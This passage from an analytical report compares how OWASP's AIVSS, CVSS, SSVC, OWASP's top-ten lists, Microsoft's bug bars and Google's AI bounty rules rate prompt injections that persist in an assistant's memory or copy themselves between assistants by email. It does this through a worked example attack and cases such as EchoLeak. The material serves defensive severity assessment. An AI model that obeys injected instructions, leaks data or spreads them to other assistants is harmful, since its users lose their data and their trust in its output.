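With Persistence at 0, the score is 6.3, and the finding drops from High to Medium.

The general result follows from the formula. Moving Persistence from 0 to 1 adds a tenth to the factor share, so at the default settings it adds

0.97 × (10 − base) ÷ 10

to the score. That is 0.77 points for a base of 2.1, 0.41 for a base of 5.8, and 0.06 for a base of 9.4. Memory therefore counts for least in the flaws that already score highest. There is some sense in this, because a security team will hurry to fix a 9.4 whatever else is true of it. But those are also the flaws where repetition could do the most harm.

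Most real products would also change by less than a full step. An ordinary chat assistant without long-term memory still remembers the current conversation, so it scores 0.5. Switching off long-term memory would therefore be a half step, taking OWASP's memory case from 8.9 to 8.7 and its goal case from 7.1 to 6.7. OWASP recommends memory isolation for both kinds of flaw and says it will reduce risk more than patching will, yet the formula lowers the score only slightly for it in the memory case.

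The goal case's drop to Medium is weaker evidence of memory's importance than it seems, because the unrounded score of 7.081 is so close to the boundary that lowering any one factor by half a step would have the same effect. The base score is also questionable. OWASP chose active user interaction because the attacker has to hold a dialogue with the assistant, but CVSS counts only the involvement of people other than the attacker. Changing user interaction to None raises the base score from 2.1 to 6.3 and the final score to 8.6, which is twice the effect of removing memory.

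### A high floor for every flaw

OWASP's ten cases span all four CVSS bands before the AIVSS factors are added, and afterwards seven are Critical and three are High. The formula makes high scores likely for any capable agent, because even a flaw with no impact, and so a base score of 0, scores 0.97 times the agent's factor sum. Any flaw in an agent with a sum of 7.5, like the one in the memory case, would therefore score at least 7.3. Seven of the ten cases have a factor sum of 7.5 or more.

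The same arithmetic shrinks differences between CVSS scores. With a factor sum of 7.5, a one-point difference in the base score becomes about a quarter of a point in the final score. That would narrow disagreements like the one over EchoLeak, but it also hides real differences between flaws in the same agent.

Version 0.5 had the opposite problem, because it averaged the CVSS base with the factor sum before applying the two multipliers. *Beyond the Mandate*, an August 2026 analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, still uses that formula. In one of its comparisons, a base of 8.9 becomes a score of 6.3, which implies a factor sum of about 4. The same inputs give 9.3 in version 0.8, so the finding is Medium under one version and Critical under the other, and an AIVSS score is hard to interpret without its version number.

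The change also affected the memory factor. In version 0.5, a full step on any factor added 0.485 points at a multiplier of 0.97, regardless of the base score. In version 0.8, a full step adds more than 0.485 points only if the base score is below 5.

### Whether Persistence describes the agent or the attack

The rubric defines Persistence as the "extent to which agent retains memory". The score therefore depends on the product, so an assistant with long-term memory gets a 1 for every flaw, whether or not the attack involves that memory.

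OWASP's worked cases don't stick to this. The deepfake case gets a 0 for Persistence because a single interaction needs no memory across sessions. In the supply-chain case, where a tampered library takes over the host computer, Persistence is 0.5 because the backdoor lasts until someone removes it. Both reasons describe the attack, and the second doesn't match the rubric, where 0.5 means memory within a session. For the memory case, OWASP mentions both the memory store, which outlasts each session, and the attack, which it calls "durable".

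The choice decides whether AIVSS can tell the three variants of the example attack apart. Under CVSS 4.0 the one-session variant has a base score of 5.3, if asking for a summary counts as passive involvement. The other two have the same base as long as each harm stays Low. Suppose the employee's assistant has these factor values:

- 1 for Language, Non-Determinism and Persistence
- 0.5 for Autonomy, Tools, Context and Opacity
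- 0 for Identity, Multi-Agent and Self-Modification

The sum is 5, the uplift is 2.28 and the score is 7.6.

| Variant | Factors describe the assistant | Factors describe the attack |
|---|---|---|
| One-session | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Stored | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Self-copying | 7.6 | 7.4 to 7.8, depending on Multi-Agent |

All three variants score the same if the factors describe the assistant, while the stored variant gains 0.2 points if they describe the attack. Every variant is rated High in both cases, and OWASP tells analysts to treat scores within the same band as equivalent. AIVSS moves the attack up a band because of the assistant's capabilities, even for the variant that ends with the session.

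The first reading is reasonable for an assistant that writes to long-term memory without checks. Anyone who can inject an instruction into such an assistant can also try to store one there, so the one-session variant may just be a stored attack that nobody has attempted yet. This argument fails if the vendor has put a reliable control on memory writes, because the assistant still gets a 1 for having long-term memory.

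AIVSS can account for a control on memory writes only through the mitigation factor, which scales the whole score. If an analyst accepts the control as a strong mitigation, the example falls from 7.6 to 5.1, which is below its CVSS base, even though OWASP describes the base as a floor. The control doesn't stop the leak in the first session, but the formula lowers the score for that harm too. It would be fairer to discount only the part of the score that comes from memory, but AIVSS has no way to do this.

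The memory case has the reverse fault of counting persistence more than once. OWASP rates integrity impact as High in the CVSS base because the agent's memory is "permanently corrupted", then adds a full point for Persistence. It also gives Self-Modification a full point, explaining that the agent modifies its own knowledge through retrieval. But retrieval only reads the store, which the employee had changed. With both factors at 0, the case scores 8.0.

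### How spread can count twice or not at all

CVSS 4.0 already has metrics for harm to subsequent systems, and OWASP tells analysts to base them on "the full scope of systems the compromised agent can reach". This is broader than FIRST's approach, which counts only outcomes the attacker can confidently achieve. For example, an assistant that can email the whole company can reach everyone's inbox, but an injection sent that way might not arrive intact or work once it does.

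The Multi-Agent factor adds points for connections to other agents. In OWASP's example of cascading failures, a crafted message passes through a customer-service agent and disables the agents behind it. The base score of 7.1 already includes High integrity and availability impacts on those agents. OWASP counts the cascade again by setting Multi-Agent to 1, because it involves several connected agents. The final score is 9.4. Without the second count it would be 9.1, which is still Critical.

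The Multi-Agent score is based on how many agents the system coordinates with and how complex that coordination is. OWASP could answer that CVSS covers the harm to other systems and Multi-Agent covers how easily problems spread between them, but the rubric doesn't make this distinction.

The self-copying variant's spread is more likely to go uncounted. Low impacts on other people's assistants don't change a CVSS 4.0 score, so any increase has to come from the Multi-Agent factor. On a literal reading, two colleagues' assistants that happen to read the same email aren't coordinating, so each gets a 0 even though the injection passes between them. An analyst who rejects this reading could give Multi-Agent a full point, which would raise the variant's score from 7.4 to 7.8.

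AIVSS therefore tends to count spread twice when the harm to other agents is serious and the agents were designed as one system. It may miss spread when the harm is small and the agents are linked only by email. The formula doesn't account for how many agents an injection reaches or whether it needs the attacker's help to reach them.

### OWASP's caveats and outside criticism

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, so the gap between 5 and 6 needn't represent the same increase in harm as the gap between 9 and 10. It therefore advises against averaging scores or ranking findings by decimals within a band. A difference that crosses a boundary between bands, such as 6.8 against 7.2, should still affect what gets fixed first. This is awkward in the goal case, where a half-point change in one loosely defined factor is enough to move the score across a boundary.

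The warning also applies to the CVSS scores used as inputs, which are ordinal too. The formula subtracts the CVSS score from 10, multiplies the result by a sum of rough judgements and adds the product to the CVSS score. *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, an online tool for ranking flaws in AI systems, avoids arithmetic on CVSS scores for this reason. It sorts flaws first by whether the analyst has confirmed that a relevant AI risk is present, then by CVSS band. The drawback is that a Medium flaw tied to a confirmed risk ranks above a Critical one whose risk nobody has assessed.

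*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* cites an older objection from Spring and colleagues that the CVSS formula is not "empirically or theoretically justified". FIRST has since replaced that formula with one built on expert comparisons, so the objection has less force against a version 4.0 base, but it applies in full to the layer that AIVSS adds. OWASP says the framework's designers agreed on the 0.67 floor for mitigation provisionally and may change it once organisations report how well their defences work. It gives reasons for its other constants, but no measurements.

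Westcott argues that AIVSS needs a published CVE to start from, that few organisations have the expertise to use it, and that its scores will go out of date too quickly. Spektion counted 555 stable releases of OpenAI's coding tool Codex between January and mid-July 2026. If 3% of them changed the tool enough to matter, a customer would have had to rescore each flaw at least 15 times. Westcott concludes that only the developers of AI products could realistically use AIVSS, although many of the factors depend on how the customer has set up the product.

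The first objection is mistaken. AIVSS needs a CVSS 4.0 score, but anyone can calculate one without a CVE, and OWASP's ten cases are all scenarios without CVEs. This matters for hosted assistants, whose memory flaws often never get a CVE. The argument about rescoring is better, but the 3% is an assumption made for illustration. OWASP asks for reassessment after material changes such as a new memory store, after significant changes in the threat landscape and at scheduled risk reviews, not after every release. Persistence should rarely change between releases. Spektion also sells software that monitors programs as they run, which it presents as the better approach.

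*Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS*, by the AI security company Lakera, argues that AIVSS lets security teams keep the CVSS they know while accounting for the cascading effects of autonomous behaviour. Lakera's David Haber is one of the project's founding members. AIVSS does this when a company compares two deployments of one product, since the deployment with more tools, more autonomy and a longer memory will score higher. That makes it closer to a measure of risk in a particular setting than a measure of a flaw's severity.

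### How SSVC handles automation

In Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), an analyst answers a few questions with fixed choices, and a table turns each combination of answers into a priority rather than a score. CISA's decision tree is one version. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, home of CERT/CC, presented the method as testable, so its tables are proposals that evidence could overturn.

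SSVC addresses spread through its Automatable question, which, like the CVSS 4.0 metric of the same name, covers whether an attacker can reliably automate all four steps of an attack. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* combines the answer with Value Density, which records whether each compromised system is rich or poor in resources, to rate how useful the flaw is to an attacker. A Yes to Automatable always raises this rating by one level. The rating is one of four inputs in CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment*, along with exploitation, the system's exposure and the effect on people. Unlike an AIVSS factor, Automatable doesn't count for less as the flaw gets more severe.

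Automation also directly affects US federal deadlines. Patrowl's *SSVC Calculator* shows that under CISA's directive BOD 26-04, four yes-or-no inputs determine how soon an agency must fix a flaw. One is Automatable, and the others are whether attackers are known to exploit the flaw, whether the affected system is publicly exposed, and how much technical control an attacker gains.

CERT/CC originally called this decision point Virulence, with the values Slow and Rapid. Its definition referred to the same four steps, so a flaw could be rated Rapid without copying itself, even though the name suggests contagion.

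Self-copying can still change the answer. Suppose a company's mail filter stops outside documents from reaching most of its staff, but one employee receives files from customers. A one-session injection would reach only that employee's assistant, while a self-copying one could spread through internal mail, automating the delivery step that the filter had blocked.

Unlike a CVSS base score, the Automatable answer can also depend on how common the vulnerable setup is. CERT/CC gives the example of a service that only two hosts in two million expose by mistake, and says discovering it is not automatable. By the same logic, an injection that works only with an unusual memory setting might get a No, whereas under CVSS the analyst would assume the setting was on.

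SSVC has no equivalent question about persistence, so a stored injection gets a higher priority only if its persistence worsens the effects on the organisation or the public.

### OWASP's unfinished SSVC tables for agents

OWASP says it is developing an SSVC method for AI agents to use alongside AIVSS scores. The tables are still a draft. ahouseholder (2025), a contributor to CERT/CC's SSVC project, proposed them on GitHub on 21 November 2025, and the SSVC project had not adopted them by June 2026. The draft's main page, CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, has only a placeholder for its introduction.

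The draft agent version of SSVC uses three inputs to assign one of four priorities: Defer, Scheduled, Out-of-Cycle or Immediate. The first input is whether anyone has exploited the flaw or shown how to. The second, Agentic Impact Level, rates the agent as a Copilot, a Specialist or a Prime Mover according to its power and independence. The third, Systemic Impact, covers how far the damage could extend. The draft leaves out Automatable, the SSVC question that relates most directly to spread.

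The draft treats memory as a property of the agent rather than the attack. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* instructs organisations to assess the level for the system as a whole rather than for each vulnerability. The one-session and stored variants would therefore get the same level on the same assistant.

One of the twelve questions behind that level is about memory. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Environment and Adaptation* offers three answers: Stateless, Local Recall and Shared Memory. Local Recall means remembering "within a session or user context", and Shared Memory means keeping information across sessions, tasks or teams. Long-term memory kept for a single user fits both definitions, because it stays within that user's context and lasts across sessions.

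Choosing between Local Recall and Shared Memory can change the final priority. For example, an assistant might read open-ended material, have a fixed identity, work alone, have moderate power to act and behave in ways that are hard to trace. If a public demonstration of the flaw exists and the damage would stay contained, Local Recall makes the assistant a Specialist and the repair Scheduled, while Shared Memory makes it a Prime Mover and moves the repair up to Out-of-Cycle. If its behaviour were somewhat easier to trace, the assistant would be a Specialist either way and the choice wouldn't affect the priority.

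Spread has a clearer route to a higher priority, through the Systemic Impact input. Systemic Impact is Contained if the damage is limited to the agent itself, one user's data or a non-critical system, and Significant if it includes cascading failures within a business unit. For a Specialist with a publicly demonstrated flaw, going from Contained to Significant again moves the repair from Scheduled to Out-of-Cycle. The self-copying variant falls between the two, because it affects more than one user's data, but leaking many meeting titles doesn't really amount to a cascading failure.

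These definitions may change. *Changes to Agentic Impact Level component decision tables*, by ahouseholder, lists planned changes and proposes renaming Memory Use to Persistent Memory and defining it as the ability to store and recall information across sessions. That would remove the overlap between Local Recall and Shared Memory. The list also keeps a question about coordination between agents and drops the one about contextual awareness, but it does not add Automatable.

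## Where OWASP's risk lists place persistence and spread

OWASP also ranks AI risks in two top-ten lists, one for applications built on language models and one for agents. An identifier such as LLM01 names a category of flaw, not a severity level.

Improper Output Handling (LLM10), which covers programs that use a model's output without checking it, comes last on the 2026 list for language-model applications. But some of these flaws let an attacker run code on a company's servers, according to Respan (2026), a company that sells tests for AI agents. A harmless prank on a chatbot would fall under LLM01, the top category. Severity also varies within categories. OWASP's severity scale for leaks of hidden instructions runs from informational to critical, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a post by the security company Invicti.

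| Place | LLM applications (August 2026) | Agentic applications (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection (LLM01) | Agent Goal Hijack (ASI01) |
| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02) | Tool Misuse (ASI02) |
| 3 | Excessive Agency (LLM03) | Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03) |
| 4 | Supply Chain (LLM04) | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04) |
| 5 | Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05) | Unexpected Code Execution (ASI05) |
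| 6 | Unbounded Consumption (LLM06) | Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06) |
| 7 | Misinformation (LLM07) | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07) |
| 8 | Hidden Context Exposure (LLM08) | Cascading Failures (ASI08) |
| 9 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM09) | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09) |
| 10 | Improper Output Handling (LLM10) | Rogue Agents (ASI10) |

### How the prompt injection entry changed

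In the previous edition, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defined the attack as user prompts that change a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways. It already included indirect injection through web pages and documents.

The OWASP GenAI Security Project published the new edition, *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, on 3 August 2026. Its prompt injection entry covers more ways for an instruction to reach the model, including images, audio and persistent memory. Respan lists three features of an application that make an injection worse under the new entry: the model reads trusted and untrusted text together, its memory can carry an injection into later sessions, and an agent can turn a manipulated answer into a real action.

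So OWASP now treats persistence as making a prompt injection worse, but this doesn't establish how much worse. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, assistants didn't always act on the false memories they retrieved, so Invicti overstates the effect when it writes that a stored injection "taints every future interaction that reads from that store".

An example in the new entry shows how agents extend an injection's reach. An attacker plants text in a place that people trust but almost anyone can write to, such as a support ticket. The user's assistant follows that text using its own elevated access rights, which may let it copy a database that the attacker couldn't have opened directly. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column by a Japanese IT company, quotes this example and notes that OWASP added a lot of material about agents to the entry. People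 similarly trust email from a colleague, so the example also fits the later hops of the self-copying variant.

### How OWASP ranked the 2026 list

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement alone. For 2026, OWASP gave a practitioner vote three-quarters of the weight and incident data a quarter, keeping the data's share low so that one year of noisy data couldn't override the vote. The project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, told the security company ReversingLabs that the project's classifiers could sort 6,639 of them, or about 86%, and that the rest had too little detail.

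Constantin (2026) points out in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* that Wilson, who co-led the new edition, also works for a security company. The project's new sponsors include the security companies WitnessAI and Evoke Security (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2026). These commercial ties are a good reason to check the vote against data, though they don't discredit it.

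Prompt injection came first in the vote, but on incident counts alone it would have fallen outside the top ten. It isn't obvious how it kept first place. If OWASP had averaged ranks, prompt injection's best possible result would have been

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

The vote and the data agreed about sensitive information disclosure. If it came second in both, its average rank of 2 would have put it ahead of prompt injection. OWASP probably combined the underlying scores instead of the ranks, so a big enough lead in the vote could outweigh a poor result in the data.

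The incident data did change the ranking of other entries. Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh because it ranked near the top in the incident record, even though voters ranked it near the bottom. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth to third, supported by both the votes and the incident record.

### Whether a "defense effect" explains the low count

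OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes its reasoning: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, but OWASP needs evidence for it other than the low count, because a high count would also have seemed to justify ranking prompt injection first.

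Defence may not be the full explanation. Companies also work hard to prevent leaks of sensitive data, yet leaks rank high in the incident record. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that OWASP's Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem", and OWASP's Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Defences outside the model, such as tight limits on what an agent can do, could still keep the number of successful attacks low.

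The count could also be low because vendors fix some hosted assistants without a public record, and because a victim may never notice a false memory influencing an assistant's answers.

Another possibility is that OWASP's classifiers filed injections under the harm they caused. EchoLeak, for instance, began with an injection and ended with a data leak, so it could reasonably count as either. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), an article about an OWASP report from June, offers some support for this explanation. If injection drives most agent failures but hardly appears in the August count, some of those failures may be in other categories. However, the August data also included applications that aren't agents, so the two findings aren't directly comparable.

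Or attackers may simply prefer easier methods.

Logs of attempted attacks would help distinguish these explanations. If defences are responsible, companies should be blocking many injections, and more injections should succeed against products with weaker defences. If attackers are using other methods, attempts should be rare everywhere. Vendors' private records would show how many valid reports never led to a public entry. OWASP could test the filing explanation by having people label a sample of its incidents twice, once by how each began and once by the harm it caused.

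New European rules may eventually produce better data. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting within 24 hours. But the reports go to national response teams, and Constantin notes that the law governs products, not how customers deploy agents.

The defence effect wouldn't show that prompt injection is the largest remaining risk, even if OWASP is right about it. Defences that work reduce the risk for the organisations that have them, so the effect would be a reason to keep paying for those defences rather than to rank prompt injection first. A single count for all prompt injections also doesn't show whether the stored or self-copying kinds do more harm than the rest.

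### What the list for agents adds

OWASP released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025, although it labelled the edition 2026, as CyberSaint's *What Is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI?* explains. Three of its entries bear directly on persistence and spread. The leaders of the project describe them briefly in a launch post (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*):

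- **Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06)** changes an agent's behaviour "long after the initial interaction". Their example is an attack on Gemini's memory.
- **Insecure Inter-Agent Communication (ASI07)** includes forged messages between agents that misdirect whole groups of them.
- **Cascading Failures (ASI08)** occur when false signals pass through automated systems and do more damage as they go.

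Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that none of the ten risks is theoretical, but they name no incident for ASI07 or ASI08. Their post therefore offers more support for persistence as a practical problem than for spread.

OWASP uses the first list for models that are components of an application and the second for models that act. It considers a model an actor when it can call tools, carry memory between sessions, and cause effects in other systems. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a post by the security company Mend.io, turns these criteria into questions about any AI component: whether it can call tools, whether it carries information between sessions, and what it can write to. The last two questions are also a quick check on whether an injection could persist or spread.

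The two lists overlap on memory. Carrying memory between sessions is one of the things that moves a model onto the agentic list, but OWASP has also added memory persistence to the prompt injection entry on the other list. OWASP advises reading both lists for cases near the boundary.

### The three variants under both lists

The example attack has at least one clear label on each list, and several arguable ones.

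| Variant | LLM applications list | Agentic list |
|---|---|---|
| One-session | LLM01 and LLM02; arguably LLM07 | ASI01 |
| Stored | As above; arguably LLM05 or LLM09 | ASI01 and ASI06 |
| Self-copying | As for one-session, plus LLM03 if the assistant has no need to send email | ASI01; arguably ASI07 and ASI08 |

All three variants are prompt injections that disclose information. The false statement could also count as misinformation. OWASP defines misinformation by whether wrong output seems credible enough to influence a decision, so an attacker's lie can qualify as well as a model's mistake. The closest precedent on the agentic list is EchoLeak, which Sotiropoulos and colleagues place under Agent Goal Hijack.

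The stored variant fits ASI06 easily but is harder to place on the other list. According to Respan, Data and Model Poisoning covers data that a system retrieves or reuses as well as training data, so it could include a saved memory. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses covers the search technology behind retrieval stores and AI memory, according to an SC Media article produced in partnership with OWASP. Because this category is about flaws in the search itself, the stored variant belongs there if the attacker exploits the search to make the hostile entry come up for unrelated questions, not merely because the assistant keeps its memories in a searchable store.

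Neither list has a category specifically for self-copying injections. Excessive Agency fits if the assistant has more access than its job requires. Respan gives the example of a tool that only needs to read a mailbox but can also send from it. If sending email is part of the assistant's job, the label is harder to justify.

ASI07 is a looser match, because the emails come from the colleague's own account and the assistants may not be part of a system for communicating with each other. ASI08 fits the way the injection passes from one assistant to the next, but each assistant does the same small harm, so the damage grows only with the number of victims. An injection that disrupted a chain of business processes would be a much clearer case of ASI08.

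### What overlapping categories do to counts and triage

These overlaps can change an incident-based ranking. Suppose 100 incidents all begin with a prompt injection. Sixty end in a data leak, 25 in an unauthorised action and 15 in another harm that has no category of its own.

| Filing rule | Prompt Injection | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Excessive Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| By cause | 100 | 0 | 0 |
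| By harm, if there is a category for it | 15 | 60 | 25 |
| By both | 100 | 60 | 25 |

Prompt injection comes first under one filing rule and last under another, even though the incidents are the same. Applying both rules to 100 incidents produces 185 labels, so the label count no longer shows how many attacks there were.

Persistence and spread also make it unclear what counts as one incident. If a self-copying injection reaches 500 assistants, an analyst could record one incident or 500. A stored injection that acts in twenty sessions could count once or twenty times. Vulnerability databases usually keep one record per flaw, however often attackers exploit it, so a ranking based on those records gives no extra weight to an injection that persists or spreads.

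Overlapping labels can help with triage, the sorting of reports by urgency and by who should handle them, because they suggest different repairs. LLM01 points to the hostile document, ASI06 to the memory store and LLM03 to the assistant's permissions. Deleting the document won't remove a memory the assistant has already saved. Removing the assistant's ability to send email would stop the self-copying variant from spreading by email, even if the model still followed the injection. OWASP prefers this kind of repair, since it advises developers to assume that injections will succeed and to limit the consequences.

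A security team that opens a separate ticket for each label may count one attack as four problems, or close all the tickets after making one repair. A single ticket with several labels and a checklist of repairs is safer. The severity should come from a separate assessment under CVSS, OWASP's own AIVSS or the vendor's scale.

Each label also needs a year. LLM06 changed from Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition to Unbounded Consumption in the 2026 edition, so readers could mistake an old finding about an assistant with too much access to email for one about computing costs.

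## What vendors' bug bars and bounty rules count

Vendors assess reports under their own rules, not OWASP's categories. Microsoft publishes bounty rules and bug bars, which are tables of severity levels for types of vulnerability. Google and OpenAI set out their criteria for injections in bounty rules.

### Microsoft's AI bug bar

Microsoft uses four severity levels: Critical, Important, Moderate and Low. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), members of a Microsoft working group, wrote an early AI supplement to the company's general bug bar, and a separate bug bar for AI systems followed in 2023. In the current version, Microsoft rates a prompt injection by what it lets an attacker do to someone else.

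| What the attacker can do | Severity |
|---|---|
| Steal another user's data or perform privileged actions on their behalf, with no user interaction | Critical |
| The same, with some user interaction, such as one or more clicks | Important |
| Influence or manipulate the output | "Content-related issue" |

The last entry takes the place of a severity level. Microsoft assesses content-related issues separately, under its Responsible AI principles, so a false statement in a summary is unrated rather than rated Low.

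Microsoft's table has no separate level for persistence or spread. The amount of data doesn't matter either, so stealing one meeting title falls in the same row as stealing a mailbox. But Microsoft uses the table as a guideline, considers ease of exploitation, and reserves the right to classify anything the table doesn't cover.

Microsoft used to treat manipulated output as more serious. In *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023), the company said it would assign higher severity if other users saw the manipulated response or if it affected decisions about them. Only manipulation that the attacker alone would see was out of scope. The false statement in the example attack would have counted in 2023, because the employee who sees it isn't the attacker. Now it counts only if it leads to a specific security impact, such as a data leak. In a post on its defences,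 Microsoft (2025) similarly distinguishes manipulated output that leads to security impacts from output that doesn't.

This matters for stored injections because some of them only change output. Microsoft (2026) describes attempts to influence which sources an assistant recommends, including through its memory. A planted preference could bias an assistant's advice for months. If it does nothing else, it is a content-related issue under the AI bug bar, just like a single biased answer.

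Microsoft is much stricter about poisoned training data. It rates a flaw Critical if an attacker tampers with a model during training and the model then generates content for other users, even without a data leak or a privileged action. One justification is that a poisoned model may serve everyone who uses the product, while a poisoned memory usually affects one person. A poisoned retrieval store that serves a whole department falls between the two. Microsoft's training category doesn't cover it, however many people rely on the store, because the poisoning happens after training.

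### Lasting tampering and worms in the Windows bug bar

Microsoft's bug bar for Windows grades tampering by how long it lasts. It has separate ratings for servers and for clients (software that runs on a user's own computer).

| Type of tampering | Server | Client |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting change in a common or default scenario | Important | Important |
| Lasting change in a specific scenario | Moderate | No entry |
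| Temporary change in a common or default scenario | Moderate | Low |
| Temporary change in a specific scenario | Low | Low |

Persistence raises severity by one level on a server and can raise it by two on a client, from Low to Important. A change counts as persistent if it survives a restart, as a saved memory normally does.

Microsoft lists browser cache poisoning as an example of an Important flaw. A browser keeps copies of web content to avoid downloading it again, so an attacker who alters a copy can affect later visits. Something similar happens when an assistant retrieves a poisoned memory.

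Another Windows rule favours a higher rating for the stored variant. If an attacker can cause a worse outcome by combining a flaw with a feature that works as designed, Microsoft rates the flaw at the higher level. Saving memories is such a feature. By this logic, an injection that uses it to reach memory should get the rating for lasting tampering, even if the injection alone would have changed only one answer.

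A hosted assistant isn't Windows software, however, and Microsoft has a separate bug bar for online services, so the Windows levels are only a precedent for rating a flaw in Copilot. The tampering category does apply, since Microsoft wrote in 2023 that its existing categories automatically cover AI systems, giving the example of someone directly modifying a trained model's stored weights. Microsoft has also used the category for Copilot. A record on the security company Intruder's vulnerability tracker describes a command injection in Microsoft Copilot that allows tampering over a network, with a High integrity impact and a CVSS score of 7.5. The description doesn't specify whether the tampering lasted.

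Microsoft's summaries of the Critical level for both servers and clients begin with "Network Worms". The flaws listed underneath all involve elevation of privilege, which means running code or gaining more access than the attacker should have. A self-copying injection could qualify if it lets an outsider use an employee's access to send email. But an injection that misused the same access in a single session would also qualify, so the rating doesn't depend on copying.

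The Windows rules on user interaction are more closely related to spread. Microsoft lowers some ratings if an attack needs "extensive" interaction, such as typing a web address or clicking through a warning. It says this helps separate "fast spreading and wormable" flaws from those that spread more slowly because a person has to act. Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)*, an illustrative table for setting up security processes, likewise lets user interaction lower some server flaws from Critical to Important.

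The AI bug bar probably separates Critical from Important for a similar reason, in which case it already takes some account of spread. But the need for user interaction is a poor guide to whether a prompt injection copies itself. EchoLeak needed no interaction and didn't copy itself, while the self-copying variant might need each recipient to ask for a summary. The AI bug bar is also more lenient than the Windows bug bar towards flaws that need a click. One click is enough to lower a prompt injection to Important, but a code-execution flaw that needs one click can still be Critical under the Windows bug bar, where clicking a link or previewing an email isn't extensive interaction.

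### Google's category for persistent manipulation

Google's dedicated reward programme for AI flaws includes a category for persistence. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced the programme on 6 October 2025 in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. It has eight categories, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The most serious, which Google calls rogue actions, covers attacks that change a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact".

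SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes what qualifies and gives the largest rewards. Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* adds the caps for context manipulation and phishing. These were the top base rewards at launch:

| Category | What qualifies | Top base reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Changes to a victim's account or data with a clear security impact | $20,000 |
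| Sensitive data exfiltration | Leaks of sensitive information without the user's approval | $15,000 |
| Context manipulation | Persistent manipulation of a victim's AI environment | $5,000 |
| Phishing enablement | Persistent, cross-user injection of web code on a Google site, without a warning that it is user content | $5,000 |

The top amounts are for flagship products, including Search, the Gemini apps and core Workspace programs such as Gmail. Reports of rogue actions in standard products, such as AI Studio, earn up to $15,000.

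SecurityWeek reports that prompt injections are out of scope for Google's AI bug bounty, which seems to contradict the table. But according to heise's launch article, *Google*, the company accepts injections that are invisible to the victim and change the state of the victim's account. Both articles could be right if Google rejects reports that show only that a model followed an injection, but pays for what an injection achieves. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, Google wants people to report content problems through the products themselves.

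Google uses persistence to decide whether some reports qualify. A report of a planted memory can earn a reward for context manipulation even if no one has shown that the memory causes a leak. Phishing enablement and denial of service also require persistence.

But persistence doesn't add to the reward for a more serious harm. A single panel reviews each report and pays only the highest reward the report qualifies for. If a poisoned memory leaks sensitive data from Gmail, the cap is $15,000, the same as for a one-session leak, and the researcher doesn't get another $5,000 for the persistence. Under the Copilot bounty rules in force in December 2024, Microsoft also paid only the highest award, and awards ranged from $4,000 to $30,000.

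Google's $5,000 amount covers an attacker's lasting influence over an assistant, and its $20,000 amount covers a rogue action, meaning a demonstrated change with a clear security impact. The gap doesn't mean that Google considers persistence a quarter as serious, because one report could move from the first category to the second if the researcher shows that a planted memory later makes the assistant open a victim's smart shutters. Heise gives the shutters as an example of a rogue action, although in its example the instruction arrives in a manipulated calendar entry rather than a planted memory.

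Before October 2025, Google judged AI reports under Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which had no category for memory or context. A panel rated the probability and impact of each attack as Low, Medium or High. In the March 2025 version, rewards ran as follows:

| Probability | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Up to $13,337 | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 |
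| Medium | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 | $100 to $500 |
| Low | $1,337 | $100 to $500 | Public credit only |

These rules could give more weight to an attack's reach than CVSS does, because their measure of impact included "the size of the user-base at risk". A self-copying injection could score higher if it put more people at risk than the attacker could reach directly.

The effect of persistence was harder to predict, because the probability rating depended partly on how likely the victim was to discover the attack. A hidden entry that acts only occasionally may go unnoticed for months, which would raise the rating. But an entry that adds a false statement every day gives the victim many chances to spot it. The rating could also fall if the assistant displays a notice whenever it saves a memory.

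Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes the move to a dedicated programme as a way to give researchers more clarity about scope and rewards. It probably did so for memory poisoning, since one of the new categories mentions persistence. There is still no equivalent category for an injection that copies itself from one assistant to another.

### OpenAI's 50% threshold

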